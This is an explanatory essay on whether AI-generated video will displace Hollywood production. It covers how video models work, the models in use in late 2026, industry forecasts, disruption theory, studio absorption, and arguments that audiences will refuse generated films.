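# Will AI-generated video displace Hollywood production? The arguments, and the evidence on whether audiences can tell

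## What generated video is, how films are made, and what displacement would mean

Generated video is video that a trained model produces without a camera recording or a hand-built 3D scene. A user types a description or supplies a picture and gets several seconds of footage, usually with sound. Many viewers mistake these clips for camera footage, and the first fully generated feature films are reaching cinemas. Film workers, studio executives, investors and AI developers are arguing over whether the technology will displace Hollywood, meaning the American studios and the production system around them.

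Media executives differ widely on how much AI will disrupt production. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders. One of them, Sean Bailey, founder of B5 Studios, had gone through the whole workflow from first idea to distribution and expected that "every single piece of it will be significantly disrupted". Several other executives said that generated output often fell short of the standard for premium productions and was not yet good enough to disrupt much.

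Expectations about displacement depend partly on which productions people compare. *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们*, an essay on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, starts with *Ruyi's Royal Love in the Palace*, a costume drama that began shooting in 2016 with 300 million yuan, a crew of 600 and 264 days of filming. It compares this with an AI short drama that a mother makes alone at her computer in 2026 after getting her child to sleep. The difference in effort between a palace epic and a short drama doesn't show whether the short drama takes any viewers from the epic, though anyone who starts from this comparison will expect the crew of 600 to go.

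The word "displace" is also ambiguous. A set carpenter who asks the question is probably asking about jobs, and an investor about the studios' revenue, and one can fall without the other.

### How a video model makes a clip

Five seconds of raw video at 768 by 512 pixels and 24 frames a second, with three colour values per pixel, comes to about 140 million numbers. Most of them are redundant, because a wall in one frame is generally the same wall in the next. So developers first train a compressor, which turns a clip into a much smaller array of numbers called the "latent" representation, and a decoder, which rebuilds frames from it. The model generates new video in this compressed form. LTX-Video, a model from the software company Lightricks, compresses by a factor of 192 (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, *Synthetic Realities*, 2025), which leaves roughly 740,000 numbers for the same five seconds.

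To train the generator, developers take compressed clips, mix in random noise, and adjust a second network until it can estimate the noise they added. In one common recipe, the mixture is (1 − *t*) × clip + *t* × noise, where *t* runs from 0 (a clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). To generate a clip, the program fills an array with random noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, subtracts a little of that estimate, and repeats, often for dozens of steps, until what remains looks like a compressed clip. The result need not match any clip in the training data.

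The text does the steering. An encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and the network receives these at every step, having trained on clips paired with descriptions. Many systems then exaggerate the prompt's influence. The program computes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and overshoots in the direction of the difference:

estimate = without + *w* × (with − without), where *w* is greater than 1.

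A higher *w* usually makes the video follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. This is text-to-video. In image-to-video, the network also receives a starting picture, and the frames it produces have to follow from it. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a test set for programs that detect generated clips, applies both methods to the same real recordings. For text-to-video, an AI model wrote a description from four frames of a recording. For image-to-video, the network was given the recording's first frame.

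The network that removes the noise is now commonly a transformer, the design also used in chatbots. It divides the array into small blocks and relates every block to every other, across the picture and across time, which is how a jacket can stay the same colour from the first second to the last. This takes a lot of computation because doubling the number of blocks quadruples the number of pairs, which is one reason clips have been short. To generate a test set of five-second clips on a single high-end Nvidia processor, Shykula and colleagues needed about 3 minutes per clip with a slimmed-down version of LTX 2.3 and about 33 minutes with Alibaba's Wan 2.2.

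Last, the decoder turns the finished array into frames. Sound used to be added separately afterwards. In 2025, Google's Veo 3 brought background noise and lip-synced dialogue into the same product. Seedance 2.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, generates picture and sound jointly, according to its launch post, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (ByteDance Seed, 2026).

### Why this is not CGI

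In computer-generated imagery (CGI), artists build 3D models, light and animate them, and use software to render the frames. If the director wants a lamp further to the left, an artist moves it in the 3D scene and renders again, and everything else stays where it was. A video model instead produces an array of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels, with no separate lamp object to move. To move the lamp, the user changes the prompt and generates the video again, which may also change the actor's face.

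Chinese users call this "drawing cards", as in a game of chance. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, a side-by-side test of four leading models from November 2026, lists working creators' complaints: a lead actor whose face changes between shots, shop signs in garbled characters, and noodles that twist unnaturally. A handful of test clips cost about 100 yuan.

Developers are trying to give users more control. Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references for a single generation, and users can edit a clip at a chosen moment without redoing the whole. It also accepts a "clay render", a plain 3D mock-up without surfaces or colours. An artist can therefore stage a scene in ordinary 3D software, fix the camera and the positions, and leave the look of it to the model. That narrows the gap with CGI considerably, if it works as ByteDance Seed describes. (The complaints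 in DoNews came more than three months after that launch, and Seedance 2.5 was one of the four models in the test.)

General-purpose AI models can also make CGI. 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a business commentary, describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to write code that draws an animation, so they can change a shot by editing a few lines. It also describes GPT-6 Astra operating Blender and Unreal Engine, programs in which human artists build 3D scenes. Footage made in Blender is rendered from a 3D scene whether a person or an AI system built it, so this is CGI with an AI system doing the artist's work. The examples so far are mostly promotional clips, motion graphics and explainers, but effects artists could lose work this way even if video models never become easy to control.

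### The models in use in late 2026

Clips of 15 to 30 seconds with built-in sound had become standard by mid-November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes 15-second clips (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). It topped both video rankings at the voting site Arena on its release on 5 November, DoNews reported. MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, makes 30-second clips at 1080p and reached first place for image-to-video at a rival site, Artificial Analysis, later that month (量子位, *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一*, 2026). Seedance 2.5 also makes 30-second clips and was upgraded to 4K in November (爱范儿, *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线*, 2026). Kling 4.0, from a subsidiary of the video platform Kuaishou, makes 30-second clips with stereo sound and can extend them to two minutes (杨, *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*).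 OpenAI closed its video model, Sora, earlier in the year. ByteDance reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

Ranking first on a leaderboard doesn't show that a model is the best one for making films. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, users see two clips generated from the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick the one they prefer. The Elo system turns these votes into scores, and on its usual scale a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of pairings. The scores measure which isolated clips people prefer, not whether a clip would cut together with the shot before it in a film. Working creators also seem to judge models differently from voters. By 杨's account, Seedance 2.5 is the first choice of a great many working creators, yet it ranked seventh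 at Arena in the week of 9 to 15 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Developers' restrictions also distort some rankings. In October the Chinese evaluator SuperCLUE put MiniMax H3 first for image-to-video. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) explains that SuperCLUE gave zero for any task a model could not complete, including those blocked by a developer's limits on showing real people, and that this lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5 and Google's previous model.

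### How a film or series gets made

Development comes first. A producer acquires a book, a script or an idea, writers draft and redraft the script, and an executive at a studio or streaming service decides whether to fund the film. Many projects end at this stage. In pre-production, the director and a casting director choose the actors, a production designer designs the sets, storyboard artists sketch the shots, location managers find places to film, and an assistant director draws up the schedule.

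Principal photography, when the crew films the actors and sets, is the most crowded phase of production. Besides the cast and director, it requires a cinematographer, camera operators, electricians, grips (who rig the equipment), sound recordists, costume and make-up artists, stunt performers and drivers. Carpenters and painters have usually started work weeks earlier. McKinsey groups set construction, photography and reshoots as physical production, which it says accounts for most production activity.

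In post-production, an editor assembles the footage, visual effects artists create or alter images, and sound editors, a composer and a colourist finish the film. Studios often send this work to outside companies. Marketing staff then cut trailers, design posters and arrange press. Distributors place the film in cinemas, on television and on streaming services, and commission dubbed versions. Distribution is the most concentrated part of the industry. McKinsey estimates that seven buyers account for 84% of US spending on content.

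AI tools came into use before and after filming sooner than during it. The media leaders McKinsey interviewed had gone furthest with AI in development and pre-production, where a failed experiment costs little, and also used it in post-production for dubbing and sorting footage. They attributed the slower adoption in filming to the limits of the tools, protections for performers and other talent, and worry about how audiences would react.

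Generated video doesn't belong to a single phase of production, though. A former studio executive told McKinsey that a production might once have had to close parts of a city for two months to film a car chase, but could in future re-create the location virtually. If a model generates those streets, the work of the location manager, the drivers and much of the camera crew passes to somebody at a desk, possibly before filming begins. So counting jobs by phase can mislead, because post-production might grow while the total shrinks.

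### Three meanings of displacement

Displacement of methods means that generated shots replace filmed ones. Displacement of workers means that film and television employ fewer people. Displacement of firms means that audiences and revenue leave the studios.

Suppose a studio makes a period drama and generates the backgrounds it would once have built. The actors still perform in front of a camera, the audience watches as before, and the studio keeps its revenue, perhaps at a better margin. Methods have changed, and the studio hires fewer set builders, but as a firm it is doing fine. Now suppose it puts the savings into a second series, which needs its own cast, costume makers and editors. Total employment might then hold steady, and only methods would have been displaced. (This is no comfort to the set builders, and whether studios would in fact spend the money that way is an open question.)

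Firms can also lose revenue without any change in how they make films. McKinsey estimated that if open video platforms such as YouTube, where anyone can publish, took another 5% of the hours Americans spend on film and television, film and television distributors would lose $13.2 billion in revenue. The platforms would gain only $7.5 billion, because an hour of viewing earns less there. McKinsey did not predict that this shift will happen, and the estimate would be the same whether the videos that drew viewers away were generated by AI or filmed on a phone.

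Business that studios lose could also go to another film company rather than a technology company. The film company Utopai built its own video model, Utopai X, which ranked second in the world for text-to-video at Artificial Analysis at the end of September, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型* (2026). A company like that could take business from the older studios while selling films to the same cinemas and streaming services.

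People often use evidence about one kind of displacement to argue for another. If viewers can't tell a generated five-second clip from real ones, that is evidence about production methods, because a studio could put such a shot into a film and few people would notice. Revenue depends on whether those viewers would choose to spend two hours watching a generated film over something else, which a test with five-second clips doesn't measure.

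## The case that generated video will displace Hollywood quickly

People who expect generated video to displace Hollywood within a few years have an argument that leads from the short clip to the studios' revenue. At full strength it has five premises, though few people defend all of them at once:

1. Picture quality is rising fast, and viewers can no longer reliably tell generated footage from camera footage.
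2. The cost of a finished minute is falling towards the cost of the computing that produces it.
3. Small teams, or one person, can therefore make what used to take a studio.
4. People have only so many hours for watching, so time they give to the new work comes out of the time they gave to the old.
5. The studios can't follow, because their overheads and contracts tie them to the expensive way of making films.

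The argument has two versions. In the production version, audiences keep watching Hollywood-style films and series, but companies generate them instead of filming them. This version depends mainly on the premises about quality and cost, and the crews have the most to lose. In the audience version, viewers spend more of their time on cheaply made videos on YouTube, TikTok and other open platforms, and the studios shrink however they make their own films. Picture quality matters less in this version, because a video can hold someone's attention without passing for camera footage.

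It's hard to hold both versions at full strength. If the studios switch to generation and cut their costs, then they could follow after all, and the fifth premise is false. (One way out is to say that new companies will do the generating, which is what Utopai is attempting.)

In *Fear and Loathing (and Hype and Reality) in Los Angeles*, published in mid-2024, the media analyst Doug Shapiro also distinguished between replacing Hollywood and disrupting it. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, had just said that writers, directors and editors would use AI as a tool. Two weeks later, the actor Ashton Kutcher predicted that people would generate their own films, until there were more than viewers could watch. Shapiro thought both were right, because AI would not replace Hollywood's way of working any time soon but would let far more people compete with Hollywood.

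### Low-end disruption

Shapiro's argument depends on a theory from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who began with the history of computer disk drives. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces how the theory developed. Established firms usually win when they compete to improve products in the ways their best customers care about, such as capacity in disk drives. But the improvements eventually exceed what many customers can use, and an entrant can then offer those customers a product that is worse by the usual measure but cheaper or more convenient. The established firm has little reason to fight for them, because the margins are thin and its best customers don't want the cheap product, so it retreats to more profitable tiers. The entrant wants better margins too, so it improves its product and follows. Discount retailers and minimills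 (small steelworks) both entered their markets this way.

Researchers later added another route, new-market disruption, in which the entrant sells to people who weren't buying anything. Sony did this in the 1950s with transistor radios for teenagers. Similarly, a generated series for viewers who had nothing to watch in their own language would not, at first, take anyone away from Netflix.

Shapiro fits film and television into the low-end pattern. The studios compete on production values, while YouTube creators started at the low end with cheap videos that were free to watch. In *Media Mental Model*, last updated in June 2026, Shapiro argues that viewers now give more weight to things like authenticity and convenience when they judge quality. Generated video would be the next step up, since it lets the same creators add spectacle they could never have afforded. In *Infinite Content*, a book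 in draft, Shapiro (2025) argues that generative AI is driving down the cost of making bits, much as the internet drove down the cost of moving them.

In the comparison he uses most often, Shapiro estimates that Hollywood released about 15,000 hours of film and television in 2024, while creators uploaded about 300 million hours to YouTube. If viewers found one in 20,000 of those uploaded hours as good as a studio's work, those hours would equal Hollywood's whole output.

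This proves less than it seems to, because creators uploaded those 300 million hours when generated video was barely usable. If quantity were enough, the studios should have lost their audience already. Shapiro answers that they have been losing it. He put YouTube's share of television viewing at 11% in early 2025, and on the podcast Next in Media he credited creators with roughly half of the media industry's growth worldwide. That is a fair answer, but it means generated video would speed up a decline that began without it. Anyone who later cites falling studio revenue as proof of AI's effect will have to separate that effect from the existing decline.

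The theory has a mixed record. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015) reports what experts said about each of 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had offered as examples. Only seven fitted all four of the theory's main elements, and in 29 the established firms did not flounder. Christensen and colleagues, however, report that predictions published in 2004 were right for four of six industries. One of the 77 cases is computer animation, which the experts said replaced hand animation because drawing by hand cost too much, not because the drawings had become better than audiences needed. So a production method can disappear because of cost alone, without the rest of Christensen's mechanism, which supports the production version of the argument more than the audience version.

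### Who has forecast what

Many of the boldest forecasts come from people with a financial stake in the outcome. Amit Jain of Luma AI, Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway and Edward Saatchi of Fable run companies that sell AI video tools or services, and Jeffrey Katzenberg, who used to run DreamWorks Animation, now invests in technology companies. Their stake is a reason to check the forecasts, but not to ignore them, because they also know the tools well.

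Katzenberg's prediction is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. On 9 November 2023, he told a conference that AI would transform animation (Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says*, 2023). He said a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and "I think it won't take 10% of that" (TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI*). Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* gives the deadline as three years.

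It isn't clear what the 10% applies to. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 years of work, and a tenth of that is 250 years. If he meant a tenth of the artists for a tenth of the time, the total is 25 years. Headline writers described his claim as a cut in cost, which is a different measure.

Katzenberg's three years ran out in November 2026. A month earlier, an article on 钛媒体 noted that no AI feature had yet succeeded at the North American box office, and Utopai's animated family film was not due in cinemas until 2027. On that evidence his prediction was too early, though a large studio might already be making a film with a tenth of the usual staff, and the public wouldn't know until it came out. By December 2024 Katzenberg had softened his position, telling a Fortune conference that filmmakers found the tools helpful and that AI was "inspiring them" (Fortune, 2024).

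Jain's forecasts are about price. In July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Amit Jain on Luma AI's multimodal models serving tens of millions* (2025), he described production costs falling from between $100,000 and $1 million a minute to between $10 and $100. He thought this would favour studios that own characters and stories over those that handle production, so part of Hollywood would benefit even under his forecast. Jain also told the newsletter Lowpass in 2025 that "Hollywood is already dead if it continues on its current path", but he said this had nothing to do with AI and blamed consolidation and repetitive stories.

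Jain was too cautious at least once. In TheWrap's *Luma AI CEO Sees First Film ‘Significantly Aided by AI’*, from November 2025, he expected the first such film in 2026 and thought it would probably be short or medium length. In May 2026 another start-up, Higgsfield, brought *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute generated film, to the Cannes film market.

*Runway CEO says AI could help Hollywood make 50 films* (2026) reported that Valenzuela, a co-founder of Runway, suggested a studio should take the $100 million it spends on one film and make 50 films instead, at $2 million each. The advice assumes that studios can change how they work, so it belongs with the production version and contradicts the fifth premise.

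Saatchi imagines a different future, closer to Kutcher's. Fable's Showrunner service generates animated episodes from users' prompts, so the viewer is also the producer. The venture investor Sunny Dhillon (2025), in *AI video has come for Hollywood. Is it ready?*, described a system that would make you a show on the spot if there was none you wanted to watch, and said that work made by or with AI "may very well become the majority of what we are watching".

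Shapiro is less specific about when Hollywood will be displaced. In 2024 he told a conference that he had expected platforms that take a user from an idea to a finished film within five to ten years, and now thought "three to five", according to the trade site NAB Amplify. That means between 2027 and 2029, but Hollywood could survive for some time after such platforms arrive.

### How the premises hold up

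Quality has the best support of the five. In January 2026, viewers in Runway's *The Turing Reel* judged whether five-second clips were real or generated and were right 57% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. The main objection is that a film requires far more than convincing clips. An actor has to keep the same face for two hours and change expression as the director wants. In February 2025 Shapiro listed most of the problems: faces, lip movements, physics and fine control. No model could pass his test, which was to show a man breaking a rack of pool balls. Still, in *How Far Will AI Video Go?*, he saw no technical reason why synthetic people should stay distinguishable from real ones, since camera footage also reaches the viewer as pixels. He added that most shots in films last only a few seconds. Clip length is therefore not an obstacle, but consistency from shot to shot is harder,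 and the creators DoNews quoted in November 2026 still complained that faces changed.

*Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026) reports that Chinese studios generate 100-minute short dramas for less than $3,000. That is under $30 a minute, already within Jain's range, though these dramas are not blockbusters. In the most extreme of Shapiro's four scenarios for 2030, the cost of blockbuster-quality film falls from between $1 million and $2 million a minute to between $10 and $20. The lower figure excludes pay for stars and other leading talent.

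The arrival of CGI gives a reason to doubt that budgets will fall like this. Studios put the savings into more elaborate images and ended up spending more, as a speaker recalls in McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*. Utopai's *Cortés* looks like an early case of the same thing. Its script went unfilmed for more than thirty years because armies and the fall of an Aztec city would have cost too much, and Utopai is now using AI to make it, with Antonio Banderas in the cast. Those who expect rapid displacement can reply that studios spend more only while it gives them an advantage, which an army on screen no longer does once everyone can afford one. That seems right about armies but is less clear for stars, whose fees could absorb whatever a studio saves.

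Computing also costs money. OpenAI was reportedly spending $15 million a day to run its Sora app, which earned $1.4 million in total before it closed, according to Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026). The usual reply is that technology gets cheaper. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* cites bandwidth, which cost large networks about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 and as little as five cents by 2025. Sora's bill also covered a large number of clips that consumers made for fun. A film company pays only for its own attempts, so Sora's losses are a better guide to the finances of free apps than to film budgets.

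*Hell Grind* offers mixed evidence that small teams can do what a studio does. Patton (2026), in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*, reports that its visuals impressed some viewers at Cannes, while critics called the plot nonsensical. Cheap images don't supply a good script, and a good film still has to find its audience. Shapiro expects the "vast (vast, vast) majority" of such work to be unwatchable, and relies on the few exceptions. Higgsfield has now opened the prompts behind its films to anyone, which should at least increase the number of attempts. But Shapiro also expects a handful of hits to take nearly all the attention. As films become plentiful, he expects marketing and familiar characters, which the studios already have, to become more valuable.

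The limit on total viewing hours is hard to dispute, but the audience version of the argument also depends on which hours generated video replaces. By Shapiro's account, American adults already spend more than three-quarters of their waking hours with media, and the total has stopped growing. Yet generated video could replace phone-shot videos, watched on the same platform in the same idle ten minutes, rather than films and series. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Clark Gilbert, which found that disrupted industries had always grown overall. Shapiro replies that media differ because attention is finite, though he leaves open whether AI could free up leisure time, for example through self-driving cars.

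Finally, Shapiro argued in 2024 that the studios would be unable to follow, for three reasons. The 2023 strikes had left actors and writers distrustful, and the models were too hard to control for demanding directors. The third reason was copyright. A studio that used a model trained on other people's films would either infringe their rights or implicitly accept that such training is fair use, which would weaken its claim to its own films.

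Since then the studios have started to follow. Hindustan Times' *Hollywood is entering its AI era* (2026) describes AI as quietly playing a role in every aspect of film-making, and the Russian site Фильм Про, summarising a feature in Variety, reports that producers now talk openly about what it saves them. But the media commentator Robert Tercek argues in *Hollywood and GenAI* that studios use AI so cautiously that competitors who use it differently are bound to take them by surprise. Christensen's work provides a precedent, in which established firms such as RCA also adopted the transistor but put it into products they already sold, while Sony found new customers.

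This reply is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it. Its defenders can say that studios avoiding AI are unable to follow, and that studios using it have adopted it in the wrong way. They should define proper adoption in advance. Christensen and colleagues offer one definition, based on established firms that survived by setting up a separate unit free to work in its own way. Shapiro has also moved towards accepting that some incumbents can survive. In the subtitle of a January 2026 chapter of *Infinite Content*, he wrote that they "aren't necessarily toast", and by June he expected some to adapt and most to fail.

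### What would show the premises false

All five premises are empirical, although the third is partly inferred from the first two and the limit on hours in a day does not need testing.

The quality premise would be wrong if viewers could still spot AI footage in whole scenes of people talking and reacting, even as the models improved. Testing the cost premise would require someone to publish the full accounts of an AI-generated film made to studio standard, including wages and discarded attempts. That premise would be wrong if such films still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute after several more years of cheaper computing.

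The end of Shapiro's window, 2029, is a reasonable date to check the claim about small teams. If the tools are cheap by then and no tiny team has drawn a studio-sized audience, something other than production cost was keeping small teams out. Testing the claim about viewing hours requires data that follow the same people over time. That claim fails if people who start watching generated video still watch as many films and series as before.

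The fifth premise could be refuted soonest, by a major studio regularly releasing mostly generated features at a fraction of its usual cost. In 2024 Shapiro thought even the first such film was a very long way off. The audience version as a whole can be tested against a 2015 definition by Christensen and two co-authors, quoted in Marketing Dictionary's *Disruptive Innovation*, which says disruption has occurred when mainstream customers start adopting the entrants' offerings in volume. For Hollywood, those customers are the people who now pay for cinema tickets and streaming subscriptions.

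## The case that Hollywood will absorb it, and the case that audiences will refuse it

People who doubt that AI-generated video will displace Hollywood disagree about what viewers want. Some, who tend to run studios or make films for them, expect the industry to absorb it as one more production tool, used to generate crowd scenes, for example. Others, including performers, some directors and many critics, expect audiences to refuse films that people didn't make.

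### One more production tool

According to the absorption argument, film-makers would adopt AI video generation as they adopted earlier inventions, and keep making films. Images would become cheap, but taste, good performances and control over detail would stay scarce. Studios would still own famous characters, have relationships with stars and run distribution. Productions would put the money they save on images into more ambitious films.

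The most familiar part of the case for absorption is the comparison with earlier inventions. In *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Cary Woods (2026) observes that sound, digital cameras and CGI didn't eliminate the need for creative vision. He is right, but he leaves out the thousands of musicians who lost their work accompanying silent films when sound arrived.

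Ted Sarandos of Netflix usually makes the argument in terms of money. In 2024 he said there was a bigger business in making content 10% better than in making it 50% cheaper (The Next Web, *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup*, 2026). On 7 December 2026 he applied this to *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, David Fincher's Netflix film starring Brad Pitt. He said AI had made the film possible as well as cheaper, and had cut only menial technical labour (Bryant, *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible*, 2026). At the same conference he explained why Netflix had hired two former film chiefs from Warner Bros. The highest bidder doesn't always get the best projects, he said, so "you have to have great relationships" (Inquisitr, *Ted Sarandos says Netflix 'can't just write the biggest check' for talent*, 2026). If he is right, a start-up with a superb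 video model would still lack Netflix's relationships with talent.

In a CNBC interview in November 2024, the actor and director Ben Affleck said he thought films would be among the last things AI replaced. He called a model "a craftsman, at best", because it recombined what already existed and lacked the taste to know when to stop. He expected AI to take over the laborious and expensive parts of film-making and eventually cut production costs by 30%. Studios would respond by making more, such as two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one. A fan might also pay $30 for an episode of *Succession* with a plot they chose, and Affleck hoped such sales would replace the income that film-makers lost when the DVD market collapsed.

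The custom episode is close to what Edward Saatchi predicts, except that the studio collects a fee. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about taste, because Affleck expected the episode to be "a little janky", and a fan who pays for it anyway has decided that taste isn't essential.

Affleck didn't tell the audience that he had founded an AI company, InterPositive, two years earlier. Netflix bought it in March 2026 for $587 million, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). The company filmed its own training data on a soundstage. Its tools work on footage a production has already shot. They relight a scene, replace a background, remove the rigging from a stunt or fill in a missing shot. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck writes that the models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances". The business closely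 matches his argument. This suggests he believed the argument, and it also gave him a reason to promote it.

### How the absorption argument holds up

Netflix provides the best evidence so far. Sarandos said in July 2026 that productions had used generative AI on roughly 300 of its titles, mostly in post-production. A count of titles doesn't show how much of each one AI made, and eNCA describes uses that range from visualising an early concept to colour-grading finished footage. Netflix's examples are more informative. They include crowds, battles and establishing shots that productions would otherwise have left out, according to Consequence's *Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles*. Fortune (2026) reports that some productions would have had to scale back key sequences without AI. These examples fit the premise about ambition, but Netflix chose them, and it also told investors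 that the tools worked "at a lower cost than traditional methods".

The director and producer Jon Erwin uses AI beyond post-production, through a joint venture between his company and Amit Jain's Luma AI. The venture films actors without a green screen and generates the world around them within minutes, so the director can reshoot immediately if the two don't work together. Its first feature, *Young Washington*, had grossed more than $40 million by July, twice its production budget. Cinemas keep part of that, and the production budget doesn't include marketing, so the film may not have been very profitable. Still, its sales show that a film with real actors and generated surroundings can attract a paying audience.

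Other companies may absorb the technology more slowly. In July, Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros. were still officially on the sidelines, eNCA reported. Lai (2026), in *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn’t on Screen*, blames the fragmented systems and manual handoffs that media companies accumulated over decades of mergers. Lai works for Google Cloud, which has a commercial interest in selling them a remedy. Some in the industry have also organised in support of absorption on agreed terms. The producer Kathleen Kennedy quietly convened Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technologists, and in August the group published a framework in favour of human-controlled AI, according to one of its members, Richard Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*.

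Some of the things the argument treats as scarce will probably stay scarce longer than others. In 2024 Affleck listed poor consistency and poor control among AI's weaknesses, but these are technical problems that developers are working on. Around the end of September 2026, Jeffrey Katzenberg announced an AI-focused studio and said that AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months before, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. Katzenberg has been too early before and now has a studio to promote, but Hollywood would still be unwise to rely on its advantage in controlling detail for a decade.

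Performance may be different. Affleck told CNBC that *Good Will Hunting* was made for $12 million, with Robin Williams receiving $5 million and a share of the revenue for two and a half weeks' work. The film was mostly people talking in rooms, so a model that could generate battles for free would have saved very little money. If viewers want to watch a particular person, a better model doesn't make that person less scarce. But this argument depends on audiences caring who performs, which is also the central claim of the refusal argument. Executives who say that performance will stay scarce are therefore assuming that audiences would refuse at least some substitutes.

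### Absorption with fewer workers

The prediction that Hollywood will absorb AI video is about the studios, and it could come true even if many people lose their jobs. Affleck made this point in 2024 when he told CNBC that he wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business because its companies were "in trouble".

Suppose a series costs $100 million, including $40 million for effects and sets, and AI generation cuts $30 million from that part. (The figures are invented, apart from Affleck's 30%.) If the studio then makes ten series for the price of seven, effects and sets get about $14 million of every $100 million it spends, down from $40 million, and everyone else gets about $86 million, up from $60 million. Total production spending stays the same, and actors and writers get more work, but most of the effects artists and carpenters still have to find other work.

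The example also assumes that people will watch the extra series. Time spent watching Netflix grew by only 2% in the first half of 2026, so a studio that made 43% more might mostly draw viewers away from its own shows. It could then keep the savings instead. Netflix doesn't seem to be doing that yet. On its July earnings call, Netflix (2026) forecast that its content expense would rise about 10% this year, compared with an average of 8% over the previous five years. That total includes live events, however, and accountants spread the cost of a title over several years, so the figure partly reflects decisions made before these tools worked well.

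The Next Web points out that people are currently paid to do the laborious work that Affleck wants AI to take over. Matt Damon, Affleck's business partner, worries instead about films like *The Odyssey*, which Christopher Nolan shot across three continents. Damon doubted that film-makers would get the resources to work that way "for much longer". Studios could stop making such films even if they kept their audiences and revenue.

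### Why audiences might refuse

The argument that audiences will refuse AI-generated video is that they value a film partly as the work of other people, such as an actor's performance, a stunt that somebody risked, or a creature that somebody designed. A generated image might look exactly the same, but nobody performed it. On this view, viewers who know the difference will prefer the film that people made.

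SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, said in September 2025 that Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress" that a company had presented, had no life experience to draw on, and that audiences weren't interested in work cut off from human experience. A month later the director Guillermo del Toro told NPR that he would rather die than use generative AI.

Neither statement is good evidence about audiences. The union represents people whose jobs are at stake, and del Toro was describing only his own choice. Steven Soderbergh, for example, chose differently and used generated video alongside archive material in a documentary about John Lennon. The union also objected that developers had trained the program on performers' work without permission or pay. That may be a good reason why viewers *should* refuse generated video, but people often buy things even when they disapprove of how they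 were made.

The critic Cameron Davis, in *Film Commentary*, offers some evidence about viewers. He cites a video, with 46 million views and thousands of comments, that laments how CGI has declined since Davy Jones, the tentacled villain of a 2006 *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. Davis found that commenters commonly considered effects rooted in reality more compelling. The film's artists had textured Jones's face from scans of coffee-stained Styrofoam cups and used motion capture to tie it to Bill Nighy's performance. By contrast, Davis considers the production of AI video "completely unreal".

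People who comment on a video about bad CGI aren't a fair sample of cinema audiences, and they were complaining about CGI, not AI video. But they admire Davy Jones, whose face no camera ever recorded, so the appeal can't be camera footage itself. If Davis is right about them, they admire the connection to Nighy and to physical materials. A video model that worked from an actor's filmed performance would keep at least some of that connection, so it isn't clear that they would object.

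Davis doesn't expect audience refusal to save Hollywood, either. Davis writes that studios under financial pressure will use AI to cut costs and lower quality, and calls the prospect "a curtain call". Viewers could dislike the results and still have fewer alternatives to watch.

### Forgeries and the value of origin

Philosophers have long argued over a similar problem with forged paintings. In the 1930s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren painted *The Supper at Emmaus*, which leading experts accepted as a Vermeer and the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam displayed as a masterpiece. After van Meegeren confessed in 1945, the painting lost nearly all its standing, though it looked the same as before. That reaction makes no sense if a painting's value lies entirely in how it looks.

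Alfred Lessing accepted part of this conclusion in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965). He argued that a forgery can be as beautiful as people thought it was, but that it lacks originality, because Vermeer worked out how to paint that way in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren imitated him almost three hundred years later.

Nelson Goodman disagreed in *Languages of Art* (1968), arguing that even if I can't tell two pictures apart today, knowing that one is a fake gives me a reason to look for differences, and I may learn to see them. This happened with van Meegeren's fakes, which stopped looking much like Vermeers once experts had a known set to study. Film viewers might train their eyes in the same way, but developers keep releasing better models, while van Meegeren's existing paintings couldn't improve.

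Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) is the most useful account for film. Dutton argued that every artwork is the end point of a performance, and that we admire it partly as an achievement. A listener thrilled by the speed of a piano recording will think less of it on learning that an engineer sped it up, even though the sound is the same, because the pianist didn't do what the listener was admiring.

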